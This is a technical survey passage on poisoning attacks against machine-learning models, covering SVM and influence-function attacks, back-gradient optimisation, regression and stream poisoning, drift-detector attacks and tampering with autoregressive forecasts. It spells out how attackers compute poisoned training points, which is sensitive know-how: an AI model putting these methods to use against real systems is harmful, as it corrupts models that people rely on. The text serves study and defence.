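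Their SVM formula is also simpler than the 2012 gradient because it treats the weights α_i as fixed while the points move, and so leaves out how the other support vectors adjust.

The third example shows how an attack depends on the way effort is measured. Mei and Zhu used the number of days per year that Lake Mendota in Wisconsin was frozen from 1900 to 2000. A line fitted to the data falls by about 0.1 days a year, and the attacker wants to make it flat. If effort is the sum of squared changes, the attack that takes the least effort alters almost every year slightly, with the largest changes, about 5 days, at either end of the century. If effort is the sum of absolute changes, the attack that takes the least effort alters only the last year, adding about 172 frozen days. This total change is smaller than in the first attack (about 255 days), but the second attack is far easier to spot.

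### The same derivative as a diagnostic tool

Statisticians had used this derivative since the 1970s to find out which observations a fitted model depends on. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, brought it to modern machine learning. They ask what would happen if training gave slightly more weight to one example z. If L is the average loss over n examples and ε is the extra weight on z's loss ℓ, the same argument as before gives

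dθ̂/dε = −H⁻¹∇_θ ℓ(z, θ̂).

Removing z means setting ε to −1/n, so this formula estimates the effect of removal without retraining. Multiplying it by the gradient of the loss on a test example gives z's influence on that example. If the input of z changes instead of its weight, M replaces ∇_θ ℓ, and the result is again the attacker's gradient. Koh and Liang say their attack is mathematically equivalent to the 2012 attack and to Mei and Zhu's.

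The formula also helps explain which training points are dangerous. A point has a lot of influence if the model fits it badly, or if it pulls the model in a direction in which the other data vary little. The data in the 2012 digit experiments had many such directions.

A defender can use influence to decide which labels to check. Koh and Liang flipped 10 per cent of the labels in a spam data set at random, then simulated a person checking the training emails in order of influence. This repaired the data with fewer checks than starting with the highest-loss emails. Because the flips were random, the test doesn't show how well the method would find flips that an attacker had chosen for their combined effect.

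Koh and Liang's own attack targeted a classifier that told dogs from fish. The classifier was Inception, a large pretrained neural network, with only its top layer retrained on 1,800 images. Retraining a single layer amounts to logistic regression, so the training problem was still convex. The network originally classified 591 of 600 test images correctly. For each of these 591, Koh and Liang tried to cause an error by altering training images too slightly for a person to notice.

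| Altered training images | Share of the 591 test images misclassified |
|---|---|
| 1 | 57% |
| 2 | 77% |
| 10 | All but one image |

These images kept their correct labels, as in later clean-label attacks, so the attack avoids the main weakness of the 2012 method. But its aim is much narrower, since each attack targets one test image and uses a separate training set. Koh and Liang expect attacks to become harder as the training set grows.

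The derivative can also be a poor approximation. The hinge loss has no useful second derivative, and when Koh and Liang applied the formula directly to a linear SVM, it greatly overestimated the influence of support vectors. When they replaced the hinge with a smooth curve, the predicted and actual effects had a correlation of 0.95. The estimate also assumes a small change in the model. Basu, You and Feizi (2019), in *On Second-Order Group Influence Functions for Black-Box Predictions*, point out that it can be inaccurate for a whole group of training points, and they add second-order terms to correct it. An attacker who plants many points has the same problem, and one way to avoid it is to retrain the model after each step.

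### Differentiating through the training steps

The formula −H⁻¹M becomes expensive for large models because H has a row and a column for every parameter. A network with 450,000 parameters has a Hessian with about 200 billion entries. The attacker can avoid storing it by computing only products of H with a vector v. Two gradients are enough for this:

Hv ≈ [∇_θ L(θ + hv) − ∇_θ L(θ)]/h, for a small number h.

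An iterative method can then solve the necessary equations using only such products. The method still requires training to run until the gradient is almost exactly zero, but people usually stop training neural networks well before that.

Muñoz-González, Biggio and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Poisoning of Deep Learning Algorithms with Back-gradient Optimization*, therefore treat the model as the result of a fixed number of training steps instead of as an exact minimum. Gradient descent with step size η computes

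θ_{t+1} = θ_t − η∇_θ L(D, θ_t), for t = 0 to T − 1.

Each step is an explicit formula, so the attacker can apply the chain rule backwards from the final model. Let v be the slope of the attacker's objective with respect to the parameters, starting at θ_T, and let u be the slope with respect to the poisoned input, starting at zero. For each training step, taken in reverse order, the attacker updates

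u ← u − ηM_tᵀv, then v ← v − ηH_t v,

where M_t and H_t are the earlier quantities computed at θ_t. After the last update, u shows how to move the poisoned point.

For a loss with constant M and H, this sum approaches the earlier formula as T grows. With a single parameter, H = 1 and η = 0.1, ten steps recover 65 per cent of the full response −H⁻¹M, and sixty steps recover 99.8 per cent. A short training run can give a good gradient, but it takes many more steps in directions where the loss curves only slightly.

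The backward pass uses every intermediate θ_t, and storing them all would take a lot of memory. Back-gradient optimisation, a technique that Domke and later Maclaurin and colleagues developed for tuning learning algorithms, recomputes them by running training in reverse. The attacker then doesn't need the inverse of H, the stored path or a fully trained model, and the computation grows in proportion to T. The algorithm as printed reverses training only approximately. Undoing a step exactly requires the gradient at the earlier θ, which the attacker doesn't have yet, so the algorithm uses the gradient at the later θ. The error is small if the steps are small.

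Muñoz-González and colleagues first tested the attack on spam and ransomware detection, with 100 training examples and up to 20 poisoned ones. With 15 per cent of the spam training set poisoned, error rose to as much as 30 per cent for two linear classifiers and to 25 per cent for a neural network with ten hidden neurons. On the ransomware data, the network was about as vulnerable as the linear classifiers.

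They also tested whether poison designed for one learner works on another. Points designed for one linear classifier did about as much harm to the other and somewhat less to the network. Points designed for the network had much less effect on the linear classifiers. The attacker knew the exact training set in these tests, so the results show only that the attacker may not need to know the algorithm.

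In a test with 1,000 training images covering all ten handwritten digits, poisoning just under 6 per cent of the data almost doubled the error of logistic regression. A more specific attack was designed to make the classifier read 8s as 3s. Poisoning less than 4 per cent of the data raised the error on 8s from about 20 to 50 per cent and had little effect on other digits.

The attack was much less effective against a deep network. Muñoz-González and colleagues added ten poisoned images to 1,000 training images of three digits and trained a convolutional network with more than 450,000 parameters. Its error rose only slightly. In the same setting, the attack raised the error of logistic regression from 2 to 4.3 per cent, while random label flips raised it only to 2.1 per cent. Poisoned images designed for logistic regression had no effect on the deep network.

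The researchers suggest that deep networks may be more resilient, at least when less than 1 per cent of the data is poisoned. Another possible explanation is that the attack found poor solutions, because the problem is no longer convex and the gradient may be less accurate. The experiment can't distinguish between the two, but it does show that an attacker who can compute a gradient for a deep network may still do little damage with it.

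### Poisoning regression

In regression, the model predicts a number instead of a class, so the attacker can adjust an example's target value continuously, as with its features. Jagielski and colleagues optimised both together with the KKT method in *Manipulating Machine Learning* (2018). They describe their work as the first on poisoning regression, although Mei and Zhu had poisoned the Lake Mendota regression three years earlier.

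Their analysis of the gradient shows that poisoned points tend to move away from the regression line, and also in the direction the attack has already shifted the line. The most harmful points therefore end up near the corners of the permitted range. This suggested a much faster attack, which draws random points with the same mean and covariance as the training data, rounds their features to the corners, and sets each target value to whichever extreme is further from the model's prediction. The attack needs only those statistics and query access to the model, and Jagielski and colleagues report that it is only slightly less effective than the full optimisation.

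Later work also studied attackers with limited knowledge. Müller, Kowatsch and Böttinger (2020), in *Data Poisoning Attacks on Regression Learning and Corresponding Defenses*, developed another attack that doesn't need access to the model's internals and applied it to a medical example.

### Whether a linear classifier needs such an elaborate attack

Cinà, Biggio and colleagues (2021) argue in *The Hammer and the Nut* that a simple rule works almost as well for classification too, at least for linear classifiers. Their attack doesn't train the target model. It places each poisoned point where the attacked class is densest and gives it the label of the other class. The attacker estimates the density from a separate sample of data. To save time, the search only considers weighted sums of a few existing examples, so it optimises 15 numbers for a digit image instead of 784.

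They compared this rule with the 2012 attack on linear SVMs and with a similar gradient attack on logistic regression. The training sets contained 400 digit images or 300 colour photographs from CIFAR-10. The table gives the average time to generate enough points to poison 20 per cent of the training data, with C = 1.

| Target | Gradient attack | Density rule |
|---|---|---|
| SVM, digits 4 and 0 | 123 seconds | 11 seconds |
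| Logistic regression, digits 4 and 0 | 261 seconds | 11 seconds |
| SVM, frogs and ships | 116 seconds | 7 seconds |
| Logistic regression, frogs and ships | 4.7 hours | 9 seconds |

Cinà and colleagues report that the density rule did about as much damage as the gradient attacks, and sometimes more when the classifier was weakly regularised (C = 100). They conclude that an attacker doesn't need to solve the two-level problem exactly to poison a linear classifier.

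Because the gradient attacks find only local maxima, the experiments are better evidence about the available search methods than about the optimum. By definition, the exact solution does at least as much damage on the attacker's validation set as any other permitted choice of points with the same labels. If a simple rule does more damage there than a gradient attack, the gradient search has missed the best solution.

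The number of attack points also matters. In the four-point example, the density rule would put the attack point at (1, 0), on top of the two positive points. A single point there has no effect, whereas the optimised point at (1, √2) tilts the boundary by 55 degrees. A second attack point at (1, 0) makes the SVM label everything negative. Mislabelled points in a dense region only work here once there are enough of them to offset the correctly labelled ones. How the two methods compare on real data may likewise depend on how much of the training set the attacker controls.

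For an attacker who can supply a fifth of the training data along with its labels, the density rule is more practical because it needs no access to the real training set and takes seconds. A defender who wants to know the most damage a few points can do still has to deal with the two-level problem.

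## Classifiers that learn from a stream, and when the attacker acts

The SVM attacks described so far change a fixed training set, in which the order of the examples does not matter. A model that learns from a data stream changes with every example, so the damage a poisoned example does depends on its position and may fade as later examples arrive. The attacker may also have to send the poisoned example before knowing what the later examples will be.

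### One poisoned value, early or late

Take a learner that keeps a running estimate w and updates it with each new value z:

w ← 0.9w + 0.1z.

Suppose w starts at 1 and every honest value is 1, so the estimate stays at 1. An attacker replaces one value with −10, a change of −11. If this is the last value in the stream, the final estimate falls by 0.1 × 11 = 1.1. If it comes ten steps earlier, each later update multiplies the error by 0.9, and the final estimate falls by only 1.1 × 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.38.

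The late change is better for an attacker who cares only about the final estimate. But if people use the estimate after every update, the attacker gains from all the errors along the way. For the earlier change, these add up to

1.1 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + … + 0.9¹⁰) = 7.5,

compared with 1.1 for the late one.

If the stream continued indefinitely, the total would approach 11, the size of the change, no matter how quickly the learner adapts. If each new value had a weight of 0.01 instead of 0.1, the first error would be a tenth as large but would take about ten times as long to fade.

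Fading protects the learner only if the attack stops. If the attacker keeps replacing 5 per cent of the values with −10, the estimate settles at an average of 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × (−10) = 0.45. Bose, Lessard and colleagues (2025) analyse an update of this form in *Keeping up with dynamic attackers*. In their model, each new point has a fixed chance of coming from the attacker, as in Kloft and Laskov's model of shared traffic, and the attacker can watch the learner and react.

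Many learners give new examples less and less weight so that the model settles down. If the t-th update has a weight of 1/t, the estimate is an ordinary average and every value counts equally. With a weight of 0.25/t, the first of 400 values has almost a hundred times as much influence on the final estimate as the last, because the later updates are too small to erase an early error. Poisoning late is therefore better only against a learner that keeps adapting.

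Attackers also differ in what they know. A batch attacker sees the whole training set and changes it before training begins. A clairvoyant attacker acts step by step but already knows all future data, while an online attacker knows only what has arrived so far. Suppose the attacker wants the final estimate to be 0 or less. If the last value happens to be −9, the estimate drops from 1 to 0 without any attack. A clairvoyant attacker would know this and do nothing, but an online attacker might already have made unnecessary changes.

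### Support vector machines that learn from a stream

Cauwenberghs and Poggio's incremental method updates an SVM one point at a time and finds the exact optimum after each, so an SVM that keeps all its data ends up with the same classifier in any order. Order begins to matter when the SVM discards data. One way to save memory is to keep only the support vectors. Deleting the other points, called reserve points, doesn't change the classifier at the time, but it can affect the classifier later.

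The earlier one-dimensional SVM was trained with C = 1 on a negative point at −1 and a positive point at +1. Two more points then arrive at +3, a clean one labelled positive and a poisoned one labelled negative.

- If the honest point comes first, it is a reserve point and the SVM discards it. The poisoned point then makes the SVM label everything negative, as before.
- If the poisoned point comes first, all three points become support vectors and stay in memory. When the honest point arrives, the optimum is f(x) = 0.5x − 0.5, which puts the boundary at 1 and labels the honest point at +3 correctly.

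The SVM receives the same four points in both cases, but in the first case it no longer has the honest point when that point is needed.

*Causative attack to Incremental Support Vector Machine* (Lin and Chan, 2014) proposed an attack on incremental SVMs and reported that it dramatically reduced their accuracy. *Analysis of Causative Attacks Against SVMs Learning from Data Streams* (Burkard and Lagesse, 2017) studied a targeted attack. According to *Data Poisoning Attacks against Online Learning* (Wang and Chaudhuri, 2018), that attack poisons the stream so that the final classifier misclassifies one input chosen in advance.

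Burkard and Lagesse examined how the attack affects the standard measures for evaluating a model. They also proposed a new measure for detecting attacks in progress and compared it with the existing ones. Overall accuracy is poorly suited to detecting attacks because a targeted attack may harm only one input that isn't in the test set, which is also how the focused attack got past RONI. In a stream, accuracy also changes with the data, so a drop doesn't necessarily mean an attack.

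Burkard and Lagesse claim too much when they state that nobody had examined causative attacks on a data stream before, or studied a targeted version. Kloft and Laskov's attack on the centroid detector was targeted and worked on a stream, and Biggio and colleagues had cited it in 2012. The focused attack on SpamBayes was also targeted. Xiao and colleagues noted in 2015 that researchers had already poisoned spam filters, intrusion detectors and biometric systems gradually, through their update mechanisms. Even an attack on an incremental SVM wasn't new in 2017, because Lin and Chan had presented one at a conference in July 2014. Lin and Chan judged their attack by overall accuracy, which suggests that it was indiscriminate, so Burkard and Lagesse may still have been the first to study a targeted attack on an SVM that learns from a stream.

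### Where in the stream to attack

Wang and Chaudhuri asked which examples in a stream an attacker should change. Their learner is a logistic regression classifier that takes one gradient step per example:

w_{t+1} = w_t − η_t[∇ℓ(w_t; x_t, y_t) + λw_t].

Here η_t is the learning rate, which sets the step size, and the term λw_t keeps the weights small. The attacker may change up to K examples but must keep every feature between −1 and 1. The attacker is clairvoyant, meaning they know the learning algorithm and the entire stream, including its order.

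The attacker can have either of two goals. The semi-online goal is to maximise the error of the final model, which suits a system whose operator trains a classifier on a stream and uses only the finished version. The fully online goal is to maximise the sum of the errors of all the models along the way, which suits a system that people use while it learns, such as a tool that predicts changes in stock prices.

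Wang and Chaudhuri work backwards through the model's updates, much as in back-gradient optimisation. One backward pass gives the gradient of the final model's loss with respect to every example in the stream. The KKT conditions don't help because a model trained in a single pass through the data is generally not at a minimum of any fixed loss.

Two tricks make the search easier. First, the attacker can leave the labels alone and change only the features, because the update is the same for the example (x, y) as for (−x, −y). Second, the attacker flips every label in a validation set and tries to make the model fit the flipped set, because maximising the logistic loss can leave the search stuck at a constant classifier.

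The attacker still has to choose positions. There are about 10⁵⁵ ways to choose 40 examples out of 400, so Wang and Chaudhuri tried three strategies.

- The incremental attack repeatedly adjusts whichever example has the steepest gradient, until it has changed K of them.
- The interval attack changes K consecutive examples. It tries different starting positions and keeps the best result.
- The teach-and-reinforce attack changes a block of examples at the start and then others at regular intervals. With 400 examples, 40 changes and a quarter of the changes in the opening block, it alters the first 10 examples and then every 13th.

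They tested these attacks on artificial data from two-dimensional Gaussian distributions, a spam data set, images of handwritten 1s and 7s, and images of sandals and boots. Each stream had 400 examples. The classifier started from a model trained on separate clean data, and its accuracy stayed above 90 per cent without an attack. The learning rate was constant, decayed slowly in proportion to 1/√t, or decayed fast in proportion to 1/t. The table gives the positions that the attacks most often targeted.

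| Learning rate and goal | Interval attack | Incremental attack | Teach-and-reinforce: share of changes in the opening block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant, final model | End | End | None |
| Constant, all models | Start | Start; more spread out for images | 75%; 25% for images |
| Slow decay, final model | End | End | None |
| Slow decay, all models | Start | Start; more spread out for images | 75%; none for images |
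| Fast decay, final model | Start | Start | 75% |
| Fast decay, all models | Start | Start | 75% |

These positions mostly match the running-estimate example. An attacker targeting the final model poisons the end of the stream unless the learning rate decays fast, and an attacker targeting all the models usually starts early.

Overall, the incremental and interval attacks did the most damage to the final model, and teach-and-reinforce did the most damage over the whole stream. Teach-and-reinforce is at a disadvantage against the final model because none of its patterns concentrates the changes at the end. The best of the three attacks always did more damage than two simpler ones. One of the simpler attacks generated points with the 2012 SVM attack and put them at random positions, and the other flipped labels at the start, at the end or at random.

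The attacks worked well on the spam and image data but not on the two-dimensional data. This may be because feature values were limited. An example with a longer feature vector has more influence on an update, and the longest permitted vector has a length of 1.4 in two dimensions but 7.1 in 50, the number of dimensions to which Wang and Chaudhuri reduced the images. An attacker who works with reduced images also faces the familiar problem of turning computed features back into real inputs.

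Learners whose learning rate decayed quickly were the most vulnerable. With a rate proportional to 1/t, the first 10 of 400 examples account for 45 per cent of the sum of the learning rates, compared with 13 per cent under slow decay and 2.5 per cent under a constant rate. Wang and Chaudhuri suspect that this dependence on a few examples makes the learners vulnerable, and they recommend online methods in which no model depends heavily on a small part of the stream.

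This ranking assumes that the attacker can poison the start of the stream. An operator who can keep the first few dozen examples clean may be safer with fast decay, since later poison hardly changes the model. Wang and Chaudhuri didn't test an attacker who arrives late.

### Attacking without knowing what comes next

In *Online Data Poisoning Attacks*, Zhang, Zhu and Lessard (2019) classify the attacks of Burkard and Lagesse and of Wang and Chaudhuri as clairvoyant, meaning that the attacker knows the future data. Zhang and colleagues assume an attacker who knows only past data, and they treat the attack as a problem in stochastic optimal control, the mathematics of steering a system as well as possible despite random disturbances.

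The state at each step consists of the current model θ_t and the honest example z_t that has just arrived. The attacker's action is to pass the learner a possibly different example, a_t. The cost of a step is

λ × (how far the model is from the attacker's goal) + (how much the attacker changed the example),

where λ sets the relative importance of the two parts. The attacker looks for a policy, a rule that chooses an action for every state, with the lowest expected total cost. A discount factor γ gives later costs less weight, so that a cost k steps ahead counts γ^k times as much as a cost now.

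To find the best policy, the attacker would need to know the distribution of future examples. Zhang and colleagues use model predictive control to get around this. At each step, the attacker

1. estimates the distribution from the examples observed so far,
2. draws a possible sequence of future examples from the estimate,
3. calculates the changes to the next h examples that would cost the least in total, and
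4. makes only the first of these changes, then waits for the next honest example and plans again.

They also tried deep reinforcement learning, in which the attacker trains a neural network to choose the actions. The attacker trains the network once, before the attack, and needs no further planning. This method doesn't require the learner's update formula.

In the first experiment, the data came from two Gaussian distributions centred on −1 and +1. The learner used online soft k-means, a clustering method that moves all its centres towards each new point and moves the nearest one most. Its two centres started at −2 and +2, and the attacker wanted to push them out to −3 and +3. The table gives the total cost after 500 steps, where a lower cost means a better attack.

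| Attacker | Total cost |
|---|---|
| No attack | 3,643 |
| Greedy | 3,372 |
| Model predictive control | 1,265 |
| Reinforcement learning | 1,267 |
| Clairvoyant | 1,256 |

The greedy attacker minimises only the current step's cost. A simplified version with a single centre shows why this fails. Suppose each point moves the centre 1 per cent of the way towards itself, the honest points average 1, the target is 3 and λ is 10. The greedy attacker does best to move each point by 0.1 times the centre's remaining distance from the target, and the centre settles at about 1.18. A larger change would raise the current step's cost, because a single point hardly moves the centre. But each change also affects all later models. If the attacker counts those effects with a discount factor of 0.99, the best change in the long run is about five times the remaining distance, and the centre settles at 2.67.

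In the experiment, the two planning attackers made large changes early on to move the centres towards their targets, then smaller ones to hold them there.

Zhang and colleagues repeated the comparison in ten tests with real data, five on logistic regression and five on clustering. The attacker could observe 1,000 examples before the attack began. Model predictive control matched the clairvoyant attacker in all seven tests in which it planned 80 steps ahead. In the other three, limited computing time restricted it to 20 steps, and reinforcement learning outperformed it. The time limit was 24 hours for 300 steps, or almost five minutes per step, so on their hardware such planning would have suited only a slow stream.

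In all ten tests, the greedy attack did little better than no attack. For logistic regression, the published formula may explain this. It calculates the cost from the current model, which the attacker can no longer affect, so a greedy attacker who followed the formula exactly would do nothing. But the reported costs were slightly lower than without an attack, so the experiments may have calculated the cost from the next model instead.

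### What ignorance of the distribution costs

Zhang and colleagues also prove a limit on how much an attacker loses by planning with an estimated distribution. Let ε be the total difference between the estimated and true probabilities, and C the highest possible cost of one step. Compared with the best policy for the true distribution, the attacker's expected total cost is higher by at most

γCε/(1 − γ)².

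The total future cost lies between 0 and C/(1 − γ), so an attacker who evaluates a policy with the wrong distribution misestimates the expected future cost by at most ε times half this range at each step. The error can recur at every step, which adds another factor of 1/(1 − γ) to the bound. The attacker may misjudge both the chosen policy and the best one, so the bound doubles and the factor of one half disappears.

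If the stream draws from a finite set of examples, the bound shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of observations. An attacker who watches for long enough therefore does almost as well as one who knew the distribution from the start.

However, the bound is too loose to explain the experiments. With γ = 0.99 it equals 9,900Cε, but the total cost cannot exceed 100C, so the bound is informative only if ε is below about 0.01. For a stream that draws from 100 distinct examples, the finite-sample version requires about 1.4 million observations to be informative with 95 per cent confidence. The attackers in the real-data tests started with 1,000 observations.

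The bound compares the attacker with one who knows the distribution, whereas the experiments compare it with a clairvoyant attacker, who knows the actual examples to come. The evidence that clairvoyance adds little therefore comes only from the experiments. Even the clairvoyant attacker's costs may not be the lowest possible, because the numerical solver used to find them can stop at a local optimum.

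The experiments also favoured the online attacker. The examples in each stream were drawn independently from one fixed distribution, so past examples were a good guide to later ones. Each example changed the learner only slightly, so the exact order of later examples mattered less. An attacker who relies on past data would probably do worse on a stream whose distribution changes.

### Imitating or hiding a real change

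A change in the distribution of a data stream is called concept drift. For example, the tastes of a recommendation system's users may shift, or a sensor may break. Some classifiers adapt continuously, and others rely on a drift detector, a separate program that often works by tracking the classifier's error rate. When the detector issues a warning, the system starts storing recent examples and trains a new classifier on them. If the detector then confirms the drift, the new classifier replaces the old one.

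*Adversarial Concept Drift Detection under Poisoning Attacks for Robust Data Stream Mining* (Korycki and Krawczyk, 2020) describes how false data can imitate a drift while the real data are stable, so that the system replaces a good classifier with one trained partly on poison. During a real drift, false data can contradict the genuine change and slow or stop the adaptation. If the operator pays experts to label only the most informative examples, an imitation drift can also use up the labelling budget, even if the experts recognise the examples as false.

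Korycki and Krawczyk distinguish two kinds of attack. They don't expect an instance-based attack, which adds isolated false examples, to trigger a false alarm, but it can interfere with adaptation to a real drift. A concept-based attack adds a group of examples that fit together like a genuine new pattern, so filters that look for outliers don't remove them. It requires more knowledge of the data and can cause false alarms.

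A concept-based attack can work with very few false examples because the new classifier trains on only a short stretch of the stream. For example, 250 false examples are only 0.025 per cent of a stream of a million, but if they arrive together and the system retrains on its latest 1,000 examples, they make up a quarter of the new training set.

The experiments used twelve streams, six of them artificial, with one million to 9.6 million examples each. For the instance-based attack, Korycki and Krawczyk flipped 5 to 25 per cent of the labels. For the concept-based attack, they inserted 10 to 100 artificial concepts of 250 examples each. They compared five existing drift detectors with a new one they designed to resist poisoning. With up to 10 per cent of the labels flipped, all the detectors still worked acceptably. At higher rates, the classifiers that relied on existing detectors often came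 close to random guessing.

The study's robustness scores are hard to interpret because the published formula does not match the tables. The formula measures the relative loss of performance, so lower scores should be better, but the tables treat higher scores as better. The formula also divides by the number of attack levels, although its weights already add up to 1. With five levels, no score could exceed 0.2, yet most of the published scores are higher. The scores may instead represent the share of performance that each system kept. If so, systems with existing detectors kept 40 to 87 per cent of their performance under label flips and 17 to 74 per cent under false concepts. The false concepts would then have done more damage with much less poison, since even 100 of them contain only 25,000 examples, at most 2.5 per cent of the length of the original stream.

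The instance-based test is also weaker than its name suggests. Korycki and Krawczyk stress that malicious data differs from ordinary noise, but their simulated attacker flips labels at random, as label noise does. An attacker who chose which examples to flip, or waited for a real drift before acting, could probably do more damage with the same number of flips.

An attacker may also want a real change to go unnoticed. *Adversarial Attacks for Drift Detection* (Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer, 2024) shows that common detectors miss certain patterns of drift. Suppose a detector compares the latest 100 examples with the 100 before them. If the data follow a cycle of exactly 100 steps, both groups always contain one full cycle and look alike, even though the data keep changing. An operator therefore can't treat the absence of an alarm as proof that the stream is stable. Such a failure isn't necessarily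 poisoning, since it can happen without anyone tampering with the detector's training.

Some drift detectors are trained models, so an attacker can poison them too. In *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection*, Yang, Lie and Papernot (2026) study systems that combine a malware classifier with a drift detector. They find that attacks designed for classifiers work differently against the detectors, which have a different purpose and use different techniques. Testing the classifier alone therefore doesn't show how secure the combined system is.

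### From single examples to sequences of tasks

Most of these experiments used linear classifiers, clustering or decision trees. In 2021, *Accumulative poisoning attacks on realtime data* extended the idea to image classifiers trained on MNIST and CIFAR-10. It simulated online learning and federated learning, in which many devices contribute updates to a shared model. An accumulative attack spreads its preparation over many updates instead of using a single poisoned batch. It evaded anomaly detection and limits on the size of updates more easily than ordinary poisoning. *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (2025) still lists online and accumulative poisoning as topics for future research.

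Researchers also still use simple attacks as tests. *Online AutoML* (2026), a study of networks of internet-connected devices, applies label flips and injected noise to five stream learners based on decision trees.

Other recent work concerns continual learning, in which a model learns tasks one after another. *Addressing The Devastating Effects Of Single-Task Data Poisoning In Exemplar-Free Continual Learning* (2025) studies models that keep no examples from earlier tasks. The attacker can access the data of only one task and can't inspect the trained model, so they know far less than Wang and Chaudhuri's attacker. Many standard defences assume that only a small part of the training data is poisoned. That assumption can fail here, because an attacker with a small share of the whole sequence may control much of the data for one task.

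*Theory of Continual Learning Against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2026) considers a stronger attacker, who knows the current model and data, and classifies attacks partly by how they grow over time. An attack is frequent if the number of poisoned tasks grows in proportion to the length of the sequence, and unbounded if the size of each attack grows at least that fast. Growth matters because, in the running estimate from the beginning of this section, each change does total damage roughly equal to its own size over a long stream. A fixed number of changes of limited size therefore does less damage per step as the stream gets longer, so the attacker has to make more changes or larger ones to keep the average damage from fading.

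## Autoregressive forecasters: poisoned inputs and poisoned training

An autoregressive forecaster fits its model's weights to past values and then, once the model is fixed, calculates new forecasts from the most recent values. An attacker can tamper with the values used at either stage. Only tampering with those used for fitting is causative, but researchers have called both "poisoning".

Alfeld, Zhu and Barford (2016), in *Data Poisoning Attacks against Autoregressive Models*, alter the recent values that a forecaster feeds into a fixed, known model. The weights don't change, so despite the title this is an exploratory attack. They compare it to a spammer rewording a message to get past a trained filter. Alfeld, Vartanian and colleagues (2019), in *Attacking Data Transforming Learners at Training Time*, called it a "deployment-time" attack and developed a different attack on the training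 data. The similarly named *Autoregressive Perturbations for Data Poisoning* (2022) uses autoregressive processes to generate noise for the training images of classifiers, and doesn't concern forecasters.

### Forecasting several days ahead

An autoregressive model predicts only the next value. To look further ahead, the forecaster treats each forecast as if it were a real observation and applies the model again. Alfeld, Zhu and Barford illustrate this with a model of order 2 whose weights are 0.5 and −0.6. If Monday's value is 1 and Tuesday's is 2, the forecasts are

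Wednesday: 0.5 × 2 − 0.6 × 1 = 0.4

Thursday: 0.5 × 0.4 − 0.6 × 2 = −1

Friday: 0.5 × (−1) − 0.6 × 0.4 = −0.74.

A matrix can do the same work. Let S have the rows (0, 1, 0), (0, 0, 1) and (0, −0.6, 0.5), and start from the vector (0, 1, 2), in which the zero only fills a place. Multiplying by S moves every value one place to the left and puts the next forecast at the end, which gives (1, 2, 0.4). Two more multiplications give (2, 0.4, −1) and then (0.4, −1, −0.74). The matrix S³ therefore produces all three forecasts at once. If m is Monday's value and u is Tuesday's, its entries are the coefficients in

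Wednesday = −0.6m + 0.5u

Thursday = −0.3m − 0.35u

Friday = 0.21m − 0.475u.

Suppose the attacker can change each value by up to 0.1 and wants to raise Friday's forecast. The last line shows that the attacker should report 1.1 for Monday and 1.9 for Tuesday. This raises Friday's forecast by 0.0685 to −0.6715. Wednesday's forecast falls to 0.29, and Thursday's hardly changes, at −0.995. Without the calculation, it isn't obvious that lowering the latest value raises the forecast three days later.

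The attacker needs to know the weights, but may be able to work them out from published forecasts. If the attacker sees the forecasts 0.4, −1 and −0.74, and knows that the model has order 2 and that Tuesday's value was 2, they can write two equations and solve for the two weights.

### The attacker's target, effort and budget

In general, let x hold the last d values, δ the attacker's changes to them, and t the series of forecasts the attacker wants. Let M be the last d columns of S^h, where h is the number of days to forecast. The attacker minimises

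‖M(x + δ) − t‖²_W,

the squared distance between forecasts and target, in which the matrix W can give some days more weight than others. Halving this expression and leaving out the terms that don't depend on δ gives

½δᵀQδ + cᵀδ, with Q = MᵀWM and c = MᵀW(Mx − t).

If the budget consists of linear limits on δ, this is a quadratic programme. Q is convex, so any local minimum is also the best attack, and standard software finds it. This is much easier than attacking the SVM because the model is fixed, so the attacker doesn't have to account for retraining.

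The limits on an attacker's changes depend on the situation. A hacker who inflates a website's visitor numbers with a network of hijacked computers can add a limited number of visits a day and can't remove real ones. A gas trader with limited storage may be able to inflate past values only up to a certain total. The owner of a paper mill can distort electricity forecasts by raising or lowering the mill's consumption, but pays for every change. For the mill, Alfeld and his co-authors add an effort term λδᵀHδ to the halved objective, where H describes the costs. With no other limits, the best attack is then δ = −(Q + 2λH)⁻¹c.

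Some targets are impossible even with an unlimited budget. In the example, the attacker can get any forecasts for Wednesday and Thursday, but those two determine Friday's. The attacker can't get forecasts of 1, 10 and 10, because 1 and 10 make the next forecast 0.5 × 10 − 0.6 × 1 = 4.4. Even getting the 1 and 10 would take inputs of about −14.9 and −15.8, which any forecaster would notice.

### How much the optimum adds

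Alfeld, Zhu and Barford compared the optimal attack with two simpler ones. The random attacker tries 100 sets of changes and keeps the best. The greedy attacker finds the best change to the latest value, keeps it, and then does the same for each earlier value, working backwards. Starting with the latest value makes sense because it directly enters the next d forecasts, while the oldest directly enters only one.

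The first tests used artificial models of order 5 and targets for the next seven days, and the attacker could change each past value by up to one third. On four models with 1,000 targets each, neither simple attack was consistently better, and it was unclear whether the optimal attack was much better than they were. It was clearly better in a broader test of 1,000 models with one target each. By definition, no permitted attack can beat the optimal one, so the experiments only measure how much better it is, which evidently depends a lot on the model.

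The researchers then fitted a model of order 5 to US natural gas prices from 2014, measured relative to their average. One attacker wanted to add upward spikes of 0.15 to the fifth and tenth days of a ten-day forecast, and another wanted dips of the same size on those days. Each could only increase past values, by no more than 0.1 in total. The first attacker produced both spikes almost as well as any attack could have. The second produced the dip on the tenth day but largely failed to produce the one on the fifth, which was possible without these limits.

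The researchers compared the optimal attack with the simple ones on the same prices, the only real series in the study. They allowed changes in both directions, limited each day's change separately and tried 1,000 targets. The greedy attack did almost as well as the optimal one even with a large budget, and the gap narrowed as the budget shrank.

The gas experiment also lets the attacker alter past market prices, which would be hard in practice because a forecaster can check them against the published record. The method is more worrying where the attacker is the only source of the numbers, as with a company's accounts or its reported fuel stocks.

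### Poisoning the series that the model learns from

An owner who wants to sell a company has a reason to interfere with training. Suppose the buyer fits an autoregressive model to the company's past quarterly profits to forecast later ones. The owner can shift profits between quarters by rescheduling sales or large purchases, sometimes legally, so that the model learns a pattern of growth.

To fit the model, the buyer first turns the series into a table with one row for each value to predict. For a series a, b, c, d, e, f and a model of order 2, the table is as follows.

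| Value to predict | Previous value | Value before that |
|---|---|---|
| f | e | d |
| e | d | c |
| d | c | b |
| c | b | a |

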